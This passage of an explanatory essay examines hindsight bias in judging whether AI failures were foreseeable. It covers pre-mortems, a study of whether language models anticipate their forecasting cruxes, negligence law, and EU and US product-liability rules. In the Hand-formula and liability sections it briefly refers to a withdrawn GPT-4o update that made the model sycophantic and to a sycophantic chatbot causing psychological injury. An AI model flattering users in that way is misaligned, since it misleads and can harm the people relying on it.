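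The evidence for pre-mortems is weaker than their reputation suggests. Gary Klein, the psychologist who popularised them, wrote that a 1989 study found a 30% improvement in people's ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes. Collins points out in *The premortem* that the study did not assess the quality of those reasons. He also describes a 2010 experiment by Veinott and colleagues, in which 178 students evaluated a plan for a lockdown during a flu epidemic. A pre-mortem lowered their confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or only cons. This is useful if people were overconfident, but lower confidence is not always more accurate.

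*Improving Planning*, a master's thesis, tested pre-mortems on plans that people then carried out. Teams drawn from 52 army cadets did six field exercises under time pressure, half of them with a pre-mortem and half with a standard military method. They committed fewer fouls with the pre-mortem and took no longer. In a second experiment, 72 people used either a pre-mortem or a method based on imagining the worst case, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how many reasons and solutions they produced.

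Pre-mortems are better for deciding what to test than for proving later that a failure was foreseeable. The team lists reasons to expect failure before every release, including releases that go well, so the false-alarm rate is very high. A team can make its list more useful to an auditor by giving each reason a probability and recording which ones it checked.

### Can a model say what its forecast depends on?

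An AI system could also record its own doubts before the outcome, for example that its forecast about the bill depends mainly on whether the coalition's critics will vote in favour. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber et al., 2026) tests whether models can identify such questions in advance. It defines a *crux* as a question on which a model's separate forecasts disagree and whose answer could have changed the conclusion.

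One study used 59 games from a US college basketball tournament and 15 questions from Metaculus, and collected all the forecasts before the events happened. For each basketball game, a small GPT model wrote nine forecasts based on the same set of scouting reports. It then compared every pair of forecasts to find the factual questions on which they disagreed. Separately, the model read all the reports and predicted what those questions would be.

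For a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, one question predicted to divide the forecasts was whether free throws would be decisive, but one question that actually divided them was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game.

Reber and colleagues took up to 25 cruxes from each list and grouped those with the same meaning. They calculated the share of groups that contained cruxes from both lists and compared it with the share after randomly shuffling the labels that showed which list each crux came from.

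| | Groups with cruxes from both lists | After shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Basketball games | 13.4% | 39.2% |
| Metaculus questions | 39.9% | 70.9% |

The model mostly predicted different kinds of question from those that later divided its forecasts. If they had matched, the two columns would be about equal. Asking for more specific cruxes did not raise the overlap in the basketball games. Three open-weight models showed the same pattern, though less clearly.

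The size of the gap is uncertain. On Metaculus, the model that predicted the cruxes was given only the question, while the forecasting model could search the web. A second set of predictions changed the Metaculus gap by about ten points. Most of the models were small, and the comparison weighted trivial and important cruxes equally. Reber and colleagues also cite CruxBench, which scores a crux by how far a prediction market moves when the answer to the crux becomes known. The strongest model scored 0.016 bits, only slightly better than the 0.007 bits from picking the moment of the answer at random.

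A problem may therefore have been foreseeable even if the model left it off its list of doubts. An auditor can learn more by comparing several complete forecasts saved before the outcome. In the basketball games, five forecasts revealed 61% of the distinct cruxes revealed by all nine together. But this method can't reveal an assumption that every forecast shares, so it would miss the coalition dispute if every forecast ignored it.

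### Foreseeability in court

When courts in Britain, the United States and many other countries judge negligence after an accident, they ask what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have foreseen. The British judge Viscount Simonds wrote in 1961 that "after the event even a fool is wise", in a case about oil that the ship *Wagon Mound* had spilled in Sydney Harbour. Sparks from welding had set the oil alight. The owners of the burnt wharf lost because the trial judge had found that the ship's operators could not reasonably have known that the oil would burn on water.

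The owners of two other ships damaged in the same fire sued separately and won in 1966. On the evidence in their case, the engineer of the ship that spilled the oil should have known of a small risk of fire, and stopping the spill would have cost nothing. So the courts judged the same fire unforeseeable in one case and the result of negligence in the other, because the evidence about what people knew beforehand was different.

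The legal standard refers only to what people could have foreseen, but the mock-jury experiments suggest that people applying it are still prone to hindsight bias. Regulators fixed the reaction time of the reference driver in the UN driving rules beforehand, but nobody has specified in advance what a reasonable person would foresee.

The American judge Learned Hand proposed a more exact test in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor. A defendant is negligent if the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the loss. Suppose a test for sycophancy would cost $50,000, including the delay, and would catch the problem four times in five, and a bad release would cause $5 million of harm. If the chance of a bad release was 1%, the test would save an expected $40,000, so skipping it was reasonable. But a juror who knows the outcome might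 put the chance at 2%, which raises the expected saving to $80,000, and would then judge that skipping the test was negligent.

Hand's formula protects against outcome bias because it excludes the harm that actually followed. But hindsight bias can still distort the estimate of P, the probability of harm, and here an error of one percentage point reverses the verdict. A probability logged before the release would help much more than the formula alone.

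Ordinary people may not weigh costs this way. In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) repeated experiments on lay legal judgments with language models as the subjects. Like the people in the original study of negligence, the models gave more weight to what others normally do than to costs and benefits. Custom is useful to an auditor because it existed before the accident, so the auditor can check, for example, how many AI developers had tested for sycophancy by April 2025. But a whole industry can be careless, and Hand ruled in 1932 that following common practice is not always enough.

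### Rules for AI products

The EU's AI Act defines *reasonably foreseeable misuse* as the use of a system in a way its provider did not intend, but which may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must identify and evaluate the risks from such misuse as well as from normal use. They must also document this work, which guards against hindsight bias by giving auditors a dated record of what the provider considered. Hindsight can still bias judgments of what was "reasonably" foreseeable, since a regulator who knows how somebody misused a system may find it hard to believe that the provider did not think of it.

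The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, and applies to products that enter the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was negligent. The manufacturer has a defence if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. If the manufacturer keeps control of the product after it enters the market, for example through updates, knowledge from that period counts too.

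This defence excludes discoveries made after that period, which guards against one form of hindsight. But the standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, regardless of what the manufacturer knew or how much it would have cost to search. A court that already knows about the defect may also overestimate how easy it would have been to find. The defence would probably fail for a sycophantic chatbot that causes a recognised psychological injury, because researchers have known about the risk since at least 2021 and have had tests for it since 2022.

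Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence also bars plaintiffs from using a repair made after an injury to prove negligence or a defect in the product. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. A plaintiff in a federal court couldn't use those tests to prove that the earlier process was negligent. But if OpenAI claimed that testing had been impossible, the court could admit the new tests to show that it was feasible. Under the EU directive's narrower rule, a product is not defective merely because a better version came later.

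Rule 407 encourages companies to make repairs and also guards against hindsight, since a repair often depends on knowledge gained from the accident. The jury still learns about the injury, but an auditor of an AI system can remove both the outcome and the repair from the reviewers' file. Reviewers who see that a test was added later may think its earlier absence was an obvious mistake.
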